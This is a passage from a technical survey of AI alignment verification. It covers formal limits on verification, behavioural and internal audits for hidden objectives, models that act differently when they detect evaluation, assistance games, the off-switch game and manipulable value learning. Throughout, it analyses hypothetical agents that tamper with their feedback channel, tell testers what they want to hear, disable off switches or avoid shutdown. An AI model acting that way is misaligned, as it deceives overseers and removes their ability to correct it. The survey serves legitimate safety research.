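Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use these limits to make much broader claims about AI. A verification procedure is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system. Agarwal argues that these properties form a trilemma, meaning no procedure can have all three, and gives two independent reasons.

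One reason is that checking even simple properties of networks built from ReLUs (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues showed in 2017. So unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no method can check all such networks quickly. For systems that can simulate any program, Rice's theorem makes the problem undecidable. But Agarwal notes that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so only the NP-completeness result applies to them. That result concerns the worst cases, so many networks may still be easy to check.

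The other reason is statistical. A tractable verifier can query only finitely many inputs, and two systems can agree on all of those but differ elsewhere. Agarwal illustrates this with classifiers that take a number $x$ between 0 and 1, output 1 when $x>\theta$, and count as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. After $n$ queries, some gap between the queried points is at least $1/(n+1)$ wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned classifiers lies in the middle of that gap, a sound verifier must reject every aligned classifier whose $\theta$ is in the gap's lower half.

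This argument is correct for a verifier that sees only inputs and outputs. However, Agarwal's definition gives the verifier access to the system itself, and anyone who can read $\theta$ can compare it with 0.05. The argument therefore shows a limit on testing but not on proof, as the sorting algorithm already suggests.

Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. The verifier used interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of numbers through the network layer by layer and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the output. It certified regions of up to 49% of the square but was inconclusive for regions of 64% or more. This shows that the method is crude, but certification may still be feasible. An exact method could check the whole square quickly, because 32 units divide a plane into at most 529 pieces,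 and the network is linear on each. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of points, so its output may fall below 0.5 somewhere in the square, in which case the whole square should not be certified.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) replies directly to Melo and colleagues. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can determine whether any one fixed, finite system is safe. But a 1950 theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary safety statement holds in all finite systems, and Gumbau Mezquita argues that a general AI needs a guarantee covering all of them because it may rewrite itself into any of them. A further theorem concerns an operator that turns each program into its successor and can make some safe programs unsafe. Under certain conditions,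 no algorithm can decide for every program whether the operator preserves its safety status.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status under the operator, so it has the same scope as Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose function has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, but this does not follow. Suppose an agent can rewrite all of itself except a final filter that deletes any command to tape the button, and has no other way to alter the filter. Its function can keep changing forever, but it will never tape the button, because the first version has the filter and every rewrite keeps it. Gumbau Mezquita allows for restricted operators of this kind, with some loss of capacity for self-improvement. The theorem does not determine how large that loss would be.

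*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the broadest claim, that safe machine learning is a logical contradiction. Yao argues that developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules of good behaviour, but that they would need to know each rule completely to produce adequate examples of it. The cat recogniser that Soares describes is a counterexample to the second premise, since people can label pictures one at a time without knowing a rule.

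Yao also presents more conventional theorems. One is that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete. A single harmful input proves that a policy is unsafe, but nobody knows a short general way to prove that no such input exists, so the hardest cases may take exponential time. Another is that safe policies have measure zero, so a policy chosen at random would almost certainly be unsafe. But engineers do not choose policies at random, and working programs are also a negligible share of all possible strings of code. Neither theorem supports Yao's conclusion that no system can be both AI and "safety-critical".

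Großmann is sympathetic to this literature and cites a harder case. Verifying even simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially. But Großmann stresses that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* examines how much communication is needed to reach agreement on many candidate objectives. It proves a lower bound that no amount of computing power removes, and gives algorithms that achieve alignment in restricted cases. The bound limits how many values a system can be aligned with, but does not address how to check the result.

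### Questions for a rational agent

Developers do not design large trained networks with proofs in mind, so they mostly rely on tests. A test can also prove something if the tester knows enough about the agent. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, ask how few questions would establish that a robot shares a person's values. They call a robot exactly aligned in an environment if, from every state, its policy does as well as any policy could under the person's reward function. The tester only needs to know that the robot's reward function is one of those that lead to good behaviour, not which one it is.

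Two assumptions make a short test possible. The robot must be rational, meaning that it only takes actions that are optimal under its own reward function. Both reward functions must also be weighted sums of the same known features of a state, with weights $w$ for the person and $w'$ for the robot. Now take any state, an action $a$ that is optimal by the person's standard, and an action $b$ that is not. Let $F_a$ and $F_b$ list the discounted total of each feature if the robot takes $a$ or $b$ and then follows a policy that is optimal for the person. The test requires that

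$$w'\cdot(F_a-F_b)>0$$

for every such state and pair of actions. Brown and colleagues prove that if a rational robot passes, every policy that is optimal for it is also optimal for the person. Unlike Ng and Russell's condition, this inequality is strict, so a robot with a reward of zero fails.

This test applies to the household assistant. The features are, in order, a clean room, a lit button and effort. The owner holds the values in T, so her weights are $(1,0,-1)$. An assistant that assigns probability $p$ to B acts on the weights $(1-p,\,p,\,-1)$.

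| Comparison | Difference in features | Assistant's score | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean or do nothing | $(1,\,1,\,0.1)$ | $0.9$ | Always |
| Clean or tape the button | $(1,\,0,\,0.08)$ | $0.92-p$ | If $p<0.92$ |

In a house without tape, the owner can only compare cleaning with doing nothing, and every assistant passes. The certificate is correct, because alignment in this sense is relative to an environment, and nobody can tape anything in that house. Comparing cleaning with taping recovers the threshold of 0.92 from the first section, and the owner can do this by asking a hypothetical question, without leaving tape within reach. But the result holds only for the assistant's present weights, so a value learner that passes at $p=0.91$ may fail after its next piece of evidence.

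The number of questions a tester needs depends on what she may ask. If she can ask for the reward in individual states, she needs at most as many answers as there are features. Asking which of two courses of events the robot prefers can also be enough. In one example, a robot on an island gets 50 for a goal square, −1 for each ordinary square and −50 for water. Two such questions are enough to verify any rational robot there. Asking only which action the robot would take cannot establish exact alignment, because a robot that sometimes acts at random may answer differently next time.

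Brown and colleagues also study people who cannot write down their own reward function. They collect people's preferences between simulated car journeys and turn these into a test. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. A test built from real people's preferences in a pilot study was 72% accurate. If the tester can build any environment and see the robot's whole policy in each, two environments are enough to verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward. Amin and Singh's method generally needs more environments, because it recovers the reward.

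Both assumptions are hard to meet when a goal concerns the human channel. If the tester's list of features omits the button, T and B look the same to her, and she will not think of the question that separates them. Brown and colleagues also assume that the robot's answers reflect its reward function. An assistant that wants a lit button, and expects its owner to switch it off if it admits this, has a reason to give the answers the tester hopes for.

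### When the agent can recognise a test

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes no such assumptions about the agent's goals and asks what behaviour alone can verify. A hypothesis $\theta$ about the agent's alignment determines how the agent would act in every possible history, but an evaluation covers only a finite set of histories. Let $P_\theta$ be the probabilities that $\theta$ assigns to everything the evaluators might observe. Santos-Grueiro calls $\theta$ verifiable if these observations can identify it, meaning that no other hypothesis $\theta'$ has $P_{\theta'}=P_\theta$, and uses the term normative indistinguishability for two hypotheses that give the same probabilities.

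An agent can make this worse if its behaviour depends on signs that it is in a test. In Santos-Grueiro's example, a robot must reach a goal in a grid with lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 evaluation layouts, but in only half of the deployment layouts. One robot avoids lava everywhere. Another, whose objective is to save steps, follows the safe path where guardrails are dense and takes a risky shortcut elsewhere. Both follow safe paths during the evaluation, so it cannot distinguish them.

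The theorem says that if two hypotheses agree on everything in the evaluation and differ only outside it, the evaluation cannot distinguish them. Santos-Grueiro states that this is not a universal impossibility result. Whether real systems fit the assumption is an empirical question, and the paper gives at least one example that does. After simple fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when the signal was only implicit. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not that it tends to. Großmann cites more suggestive evidence from Deckenbach and colleagues, whose models refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks after fine-tuning on texts that describe evaluation procedures.

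This definition is also stricter than most testers need. They have no reason to distinguish between reward functions that differ only by potential shaping, and Brown and colleagues' proposed test is not designed to do so.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far an agent's behaviour can change between evaluation and deployment. Let $I$ be the mutual information between the agent's observations and whether it is being evaluated or deployed, which measures how much the observations reveal about the setting. The probability of any action can then differ between the two settings by at most $\sqrt{2I}$. If $I=0.02$, the difference is at most 0.2, and if $I=0$ there is none. Evaluators can therefore lower this limit by making tests resemble ordinary use.

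Realistic tests can still miss rare failures. A system that misbehaves once in a million requests has a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 realistic ones without a fault. Realistic tests are also hard to set up when the goal concerns the channel. The owner has to arrange an evening when she is out, the camera is off and the tape is on the table, and the assistant may find that suspicious.

### Utilities fitted to a model's answers

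Some researchers try to measure a language model's values instead of giving it a pass or a fail. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome $x$ has a normally distributed utility with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

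$$G\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $G$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model chooses the better outcome about 76% of the time. Larger models gave more consistent answers, which a single utility function fitted better. Some of the fitted values were disturbing. They included unequal values for human lives in different countries, and cases in which a model valued itself above some people.

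Critics doubt that such numbers describe the model alone. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the preferences of leading models were highly unstable when questions were presented differently. Mazeika and colleagues showed each pair of options in both orders, which cancels a simple habit of picking the first option but not the effects of wording. A forced choice also prevents the model from expressing indifference, so a slight preference for certain words can look like a difference in how much it values lives.

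A good fit therefore shows that a model answers one kind of question consistently. Before treating the fitted utilities as the model's goals, an auditor would want them to stay much the same when the questions are reworded and to predict what the model does. Predicting behavior is the hard part, since Zhou and Ackerman found that such rankings did not predict how well models worked. The test can reveal a goal like B only if the list includes some outcomes where people's approval and the thing they approve of don't occur together.

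### Translating the agent's concepts

Looking inside the agent avoids the problem of unreliable answers, but the agent's variables may not match a person's concepts. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that people's values are about hidden variables in their own models of the world, not about what they observe or the state of every atom. For example, an owner who wants a clean house may care about germs she will never see. If she inspects the assistant's model of the world, she must work out which of its variables, if any, correspond to hers. The assistant may track the dust at forty points on the floor and have no single variable for "clean". Some of her concepts may not correspond to anything real, in which case no correct translation exists.

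Even an auditor who can print out an explicit utility function therefore has to translate it before she can judge it. An obvious method is to look for the internal variable that is active whenever the owner would call the room clean, but two variables may fit, one that tracks the state of the floor and another that predicts what the owner will say. The two agree on every example the owner labels correctly, so the auditor can tell them apart only with examples that she knows the owner has labelled wrongly. The variables correspond to T and B, so the ambiguity about the channel that blocked inference from behaviour also arises when the auditor inspects the agent's internals.

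### Audits for hidden objectives

Internal access can still help in practice. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a language model to have a goal about the human channel. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. Marks and colleagues first taught their model about supposed errors in reward models, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that its training had never rewarded. It had acquired a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly.

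Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data discovered the objective, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, used prompts designed to expose unusual behaviour, and applied sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many components, few of which are active at once, and people interpret each component by looking at the texts that activate it.

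Only one team had restricted access, so the comparison is weak evidence about how much access matters. The training data also contained documents describing the errors that the model exploited, whereas a goal that emerged by accident might leave no similar evidence in the data.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) tests auditing methods on a larger scale. It consists of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it when asked. An automated investigator built on a language model audited them with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that use other models to generate varied prompts. Tools for reading internal activity sometimes helped, but some tools that worked well on their own did not improve the investigator's results.

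Models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. Marks and colleagues had also used synthetic documents, which suggests that their earlier audit was a relatively easy case. In both studies the researchers had planted the objective, so they could check the auditors' answers. An auditor of an ordinary model has no known objective to check against, so if she finds nothing, she cannot tell whether the model is harmless or her search was inadequate.

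## What formal models hold fixed about the human

A theorist can avoid the auditor's difficulty by including the human's true values as a variable in a formal model, then proving whether a given agent would learn them. Such proofs rest on assumptions about the human and the channel through which the human gives feedback.

### Four assumptions

Fixed values means that what the human wants is settled before the agent acts, and the agent's actions don't change it. This assumption fails if the household assistant cleans so rarely that its owner stops minding dust. A fixed response rule means that the human turns values into signals by a known rule that stays the same. An owner who inspects the floor in March but presses the button without looking in June breaks this assumption. A secure channel means that the agent receives the signal the human sent. The channel is no longer secure once the assistant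 tapes the button down. A fixed record is human data that is complete before the agent acts, such as last year's list of approvals, so no action can change it. A button that the owner may still press tonight does not provide a fixed record.

The four names and the division itself do not come from the literature, where models often make several of these assumptions together. Separating them is useful because one can fail while the others hold. For example, tape breaks the secure channel but leaves the owner's values and habits unchanged. A fixed record does not guarantee a secure channel, since someone may have corrupted the data before the agent saw it.

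| Assumption | AIXI-style reward learning | Assistance games | Reward modelling from human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | No, the model has no term for values | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed response rule | No | Yes, the robot knows the human's policy | Yes, usually a rule for noisy choices |
| Secure channel | Not by the agent, but its designer relies on it | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed record | No | No | Only while fitting the reward model |

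AIXI makes the fewest assumptions about the human. Its hypotheses include environments where an owner presses a button that sends a reward along a wire, and it maximizes only the reward it receives. A designer who expects AIXI to do what the owner wants is assuming that the reward will continue to reflect the owner's judgment.

Reward modelling is harder to classify. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a version with three processes running in parallel. The first trains a policy on the current reward model and records its behaviour, the second asks people which of two short segments of that behaviour they prefer, and the third fits the reward model to their answers. The fitting step treats the answers as a finished dataset, but the policy's behaviour determines which segments people see next, so the dataset is fixed only between rounds of questions.

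### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Most work on assistance games starts from a definition that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave for a game between one human and one robot. It has these elements:

- a set $\mathcal{S}$ of states of the world
- a set of actions for the human, $\mathcal{A}^H$, and another for the robot, $\mathcal{A}^R$
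- a rule $T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)$ for the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters $\theta$, each of which stands for one thing the human might want
- a reward function $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, which both players share
- a probability distribution $P_0(s_0,\theta)$ over the starting state and the parameter
- a discount factor $\gamma$.

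At the start of the game, $s_0$ and $\theta$ are drawn once at random from $P_0$. Only the human sees $\theta$, but both players know $P_0$. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward. The robot's policy may depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so the robot cannot infer $\theta$ from its rewards.

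The rule $T$ moves the world from $s$ to $s'$ without changing $\theta$, so values are fixed, and no action by either player can change what the human wants. The channel is secure because the robot sees the human's action directly, rather than through a report. Taping down a button would not make a robot in this game see the human press it.

To choose well, the robot has to plan under uncertainty about $\theta$. The general framework for this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the whole state and keeps probabilities over the hidden part. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the two-player game into a POMDP by imagining a coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator picks the robot's action and gives the human an instruction of the form "if you want this, do that". The hidden state is the pair $(s,\theta)$,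 so there are $|\mathcal{S}|\cdot|\Theta|$ possible hidden states.

After the human acts, the coordinator updates its belief about $\theta$ by Bayes' rule. The likelihoods come from the human's policy $\pi^H$, which gives the probability of each action for each $\theta$. This policy is the fixed response rule and the robot's model of the human, and the update works only if the robot knows it. The human may respond differently as the robot's belief changes, but only in ways that $\pi^H$ already describes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, so the players can ignore the rest of the history.

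The human in this game can do better than pursue her goal as if she were alone while the robot watches. In one of the paper's examples, she first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Suppose $\theta=0.52$ and the robot initially treats every value of $\theta$ as equally likely. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth only 1, but a robot that takes this as a sign that she is nearly indifferent will make 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are then worth 0.04 less, and the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

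The gain depends on the human and the robot sharing an understanding of what her moves signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how a robot can build the wrong thing when it assumes that the human acts as if alone. In their example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only good move for shape A, while for shape B the side and the top are equally good. If the robot gives A a probability of $b$ and then sees a block at the side, its new probability for A is $2b/(1+b)$. A robot that starts at 0.25 rises only to 0.4, so it goes on to complete B. Placing the block on top would also lead to B, so a human who wants A has no move that gets it. A robot that expects her to choose her moves partly as signals can avoid this problem, at least in the class of games that Lazarski and Fernández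 Fisac study.

The robot may also be uncertain about how reliably the human chooses. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the human's tastes and her degree of rationality as parts of one hidden type, but assumes that both players know the parameters of the game. The robot then learns which response rule is correct, but someone still has to specify the list of possible rules.

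### What the assumptions buy: the off-switch game

The best-known result in this area comes from *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in which a robot with an off switch is considering an action whose value to the human, $U$, it does not know. The robot can act at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which has value 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

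Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth $0.6\times10-0.4\times20=-2$, so the robot would rather switch itself off. But if the human knows $U$ and never makes a mistake, she allows the action exactly when it is good, and waiting is worth $0.6\times10=6$. The robot leaves the switch alone because the human's decision gives it information about its goal. The general theorem is that a robot facing a perfectly rational human never loses by waiting, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

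Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$, whichever kind of action she faces. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6\,(1-\varepsilon)\times10-0.4\,\varepsilon\times20=6-14\varepsilon,$$

which beats switching off only while $\varepsilon$ is below 3/7, or about 43%. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the human is tossing a coin and waiting is worth −1. This is what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mean when they warn against modelling the human as an ordinary part of the environment. If she presses the switch with a probability that has nothing to do with $U$, she is like a lightning strike, and the robot can always do at least as well by deciding for itself.

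People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under the Boltzmann rule the human allows the action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means more errors. With $\beta=10$ she wrongly blocks the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 12% of the time, and waiting is worth about 3.4. When the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

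$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi^H$ is the probability that the human allows the action, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her permission depends on the action's worth. The second is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, on the grounds that normal distributions and Boltzmann choices are typically unrealistic.

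The robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility and the human is competent enough. A robot that is certain the action is worth 10 gets 10 by acting. If the human would wrongly switch it off with probability $\varepsilon$, it expects only $10(1-\varepsilon)$ by waiting for her decision, so any chance of error is a reason to disable the switch. Disabling it can be the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should not offer an off switch to a toddler on the way to preschool. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) allow for several kinds of imperfect human and also find that the robot must be uncertain about the human's utility to leave the switch alone.

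The result also needs three of the four assumptions: the action's worth stays the same while the robot waits, the robot knows the human's error rate, and any press of the switch comes from the human. The fourth, a fixed record, does not apply because the human must still be able to respond.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. With the same action and a human who errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 4.6. If the robot could disconnect the switch and learn the value of $U$ by giving up 1 unit of utility, its expected utility would be $6-1=5$, so it would disconnect the switch.

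*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, makes this into a general objection. It describes an AI that gives equal probability to three utility functions. The AI starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers run for the shutdown button, and concludes that the first was wrong, but it doesn't know which of the other two is right. Suppose its best compromise would score 0.5 on either, while the humans, who know which is right, would score 0.7 if left to themselves. Allowing shutdown would then be better than pursuing the compromise, but the AI can also avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knows which function is right, and pursue that one. If it is much more capable than they are, this might score close to 1.

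An agent therefore defers only while the humans can teach it something that it cannot learn more easily in another way. After that, it maximises a fixed average of the remaining candidate utility functions, and its unresolved uncertainty no longer affects whom it obeys. An agent that foresees this has a reason to protect itself while it is still learning.

Arbital argues that trying to stop the learning by making the agent believe that it cannot identify the true utility function through observation would also remove its reason to defer. The agent defers because it believes that what humans do depends on the true utility function, and if that is so, it can learn the function by watching them. In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that making it more uncertain than that reduced its value to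 the human.

Defenders of assistance games reply that an agent with nothing more to learn has no need to defer. If the prior and the human model are right, an agent overrides its owner only when this serves her values better than obedience would. In the example above, the robot that disconnects the switch gives the human an expected 5 instead of 4.6, by her own standard. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports a written exchange in which Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the assistance game, argued this to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell said that the AI in the objection is certain of a terrible utility function, which could happen only if its prior had given every acceptable one a probability of zero. Even a prior that left out the true function might be good enough, if it included one close enough that maximising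 it gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, which would probably still be far better than they could manage alone.

Yudkowsky answered that an agent can stop asking before it is certain, once it expects further evidence to help too little to justify gathering it. He expects that any learning rule people now know how to state would by then have settled on something far from human values. If the rule were perfect, nobody would need to switch the AI off, but that would not give us an AI that lets people correct a mistake in the rule. Russell also argued that "keep observing" is itself an action, and that a robot unsure whether its observing was harmless would ask permission first. This helps only while the robot expects the human's answer to be useful.

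The two positions are compatible as statements about the model. If the prior and human model are correct, the loss of deference does no harm. But people mostly want an off switch in case the design contains a mistake, and that mistake can remove the robot's reason for respecting the switch, since the reason comes from the same design. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with small examples. More evidence will not necessarily help, because behaviour alone is compatible with many reward functions, including the opposite of the true one. Russell's 99.9% figure also measures closeness by results. Two utility functions can agree on nearly every ordinary situation and still differ greatly on the situation a powerful agent would bring about, so a prior that looks nearly right may not be close in Russell's sense.

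### The case for holding things fixed

The assumptions simplify the mathematics. Finding the best joint plan for two players with separate private information is NEXP-complete, so general methods take doubly exponential time in the worst case. Because $\theta$ never changes and is the only thing the robot cannot see, the assistance game reduces to a much smaller problem. Even that problem is too hard to solve exactly in most practical cases, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac present their special class of games as a way to avoid this difficulty.

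*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proof that treats human values as fixed may need to assume only that they do not respond to the agent. In its game, the human's preference can change in every round, but the whole sequence is settled before play begins. The paper compares the players' total reward with $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Its algorithms keep the shortfall growing more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

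Ananthakrishnan and colleagues then let an adversary choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. With three possible preferences and only two signals for the human to send, a good code chosen in hindsight would succeed in at least two thirds of the rounds. But the adversary can always find a preference that the players will communicate correctly at most half the time, so they fall short of that code by at least $T/6$, or 100 successes in 600 rounds. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because this shortfall is measured against the full total and not against 63% of it. An adversary is also a worst case, and an owner whose tastes drift as she lives with a robot is not trying to defeat it. Still, they conclude that they have to assume preferences do not react to play.

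Holding most things fixed in a model also makes it clear where a result comes from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the off-switch game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a deliberately simple model of situations that involve many people, deception and physical force. Because the off-switch game has so few parts, they could trace the robot's deference to its uncertainty and the human's competence. Had the robot also been able to mislead the human, an observer who saw it wait could not have told whether it was deferring to her judgment or had already manipulated it. Critics sometimes object that the simplification leaves out the main difficulty. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that an assistance game still optimises against a fixed model of human preferences, and that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one at all. This describes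 the model fairly, but how much it matters depends on how far the agent's actions can change what people want.

Formal models that treat human feedback as fixed data may be nearly accurate when the agent is weak. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a babysitting robot ordered to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and their mother is barricading the door and screaming at the robot to stop. A robot that treats her behaviour as evidence about her wishes will stay at home. It cannot change her mind about the fire or forge her voice, so a model can leave out those possibilities without becoming less accurate.

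"Weak" here has to mean having little influence over the feedback channel. A system with narrow abilities can still greatly influence the people whose signals it learns from. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives recommendation systems as an example of software that pursues a narrow objective too well, and notes the criticism that they promote addictive and polarising content. Such a system cannot disable an off switch, but it chooses what its users see and learns what they want from what they click.

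## When the agent can influence what it learns about values

A recommendation system can change what its users click on next, and so what it later concludes they want. An agent that plans ahead could do this on purpose. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this motivated value selection. The agent has some values while it is learning others, and its current values give it reasons to steer the learning. Designers cannot avoid this by starting the agent with no values, because it would then have no reason to do anything, including learn.

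An agent that learns by asking questions can steer what it learns without tampering with equipment. It can pick the person most likely to give a convenient answer, wait until that person is tired, or word the question in a leading way. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten someone, or take over the channel and send itself the answers.

### Cake or death

Armstrong's main example comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake is worth 1 if baking is the right goal, and each death is worth 1 if killing is. If the agent doesn't ask its programmer, its best option is to cause three deaths, with an expected value of 1.5. If it asks and considers both answers equally likely, the expected value is $0.5\times1+0.5\times3=2$, so it asks.

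Now suppose the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer will say "cake". Asking is then worth only 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask and kills three people. It knows what the answer would be, but its probabilities for the two goals change only when it hears the answer. If the agent could instead make three cakes but cause only one death, hearing "cake" would be worth 3, and it would give up almost 1.5 to hear it.

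Ordinary beliefs about facts do not work like this. Someone who reasons by Bayes' rule and knows that tomorrow's letter will convince her of something is already convinced today. More generally, the average of her possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, equals her present probability. Armstrong asks for the same property in beliefs about values, and calls it conservation of expected ethics:

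$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid a)\big]=P(C(u)).$$

Here $C(u)$ is the statement that $u$ is the correct utility function, and the equation must hold for every $u$ and every action $a$. The agent may still change its mind completely after an answer, but no action can shift its probabilities in a direction the agent can predict.

This condition is too weak. Suppose the agent thinks cake and death are equally likely to be the right goal. It can make three of whichever is easy or one of whichever is hard, and it will learn which is easy before it acts. Its expected value is 1.5, because it will make three of the easy one and has an even chance of being right. A reliable source then offers to tell it whether the easy goal or the hard goal is right, and the agent knows that the answer will be "the hard one". Hearing this leaves cake and death equally likely overall, so the equation holds, but it lowers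 the agent's expected value to 1, so the agent avoids the source. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold conditional on any fact, such as the fact that cakes are easy. An agent that met this stronger condition would already believe that the easy goal was wrong, so it would gain nothing by avoiding the source.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn these ideas into general definitions. Their agent acts for $n$ steps, which produces a complete history $h_n$. A reward function $R$ gives a number to each complete history, so it does the job of a utility function in Dewey's formula. A learning process $\rho$ is any rule that supplies the probabilities $P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$, which say how likely each reward function is to be the right one after everything that happened. This is the role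 of Dewey's $P_2$. If $\xi$ is the agent's prior over possible environments, the value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_{R}P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R(h_n).$$

The policy affects this total by changing both how well the agent scores on each reward function and which reward function counts at the end.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if it only discovers facts about the environment. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment $\mu$, such that for every $R$ and $h_n$

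$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi).$$

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in, so the agent can affect how much it learns about the right reward function but not which reward function is right.

The definition of riggable uses the average reward function that the agent ends up with, $e_\rho(h_n)=\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R$. A process is unriggable if, from every partial history $h_m$, the expected average

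$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for all policies $\pi$. Otherwise it is riggable, and the agent can push the expected conclusion one way or another.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a Bayesian agent cannot predictably shift its own beliefs about the environment. But an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues describe a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the advice of whichever parent the child asks. Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other. Asking either parent gives "banker" half the time, so the process is unriggable. Now suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the process were uninfluenceable, the probability that banking is right in that world would be the same whichever parent the child asked. But it would have to be 1 if the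 child asked the mother and 0 if the child asked the father. No such rule $\eta$ exists, so the process is influenceable, and the child's choice of parent helps decide the career.

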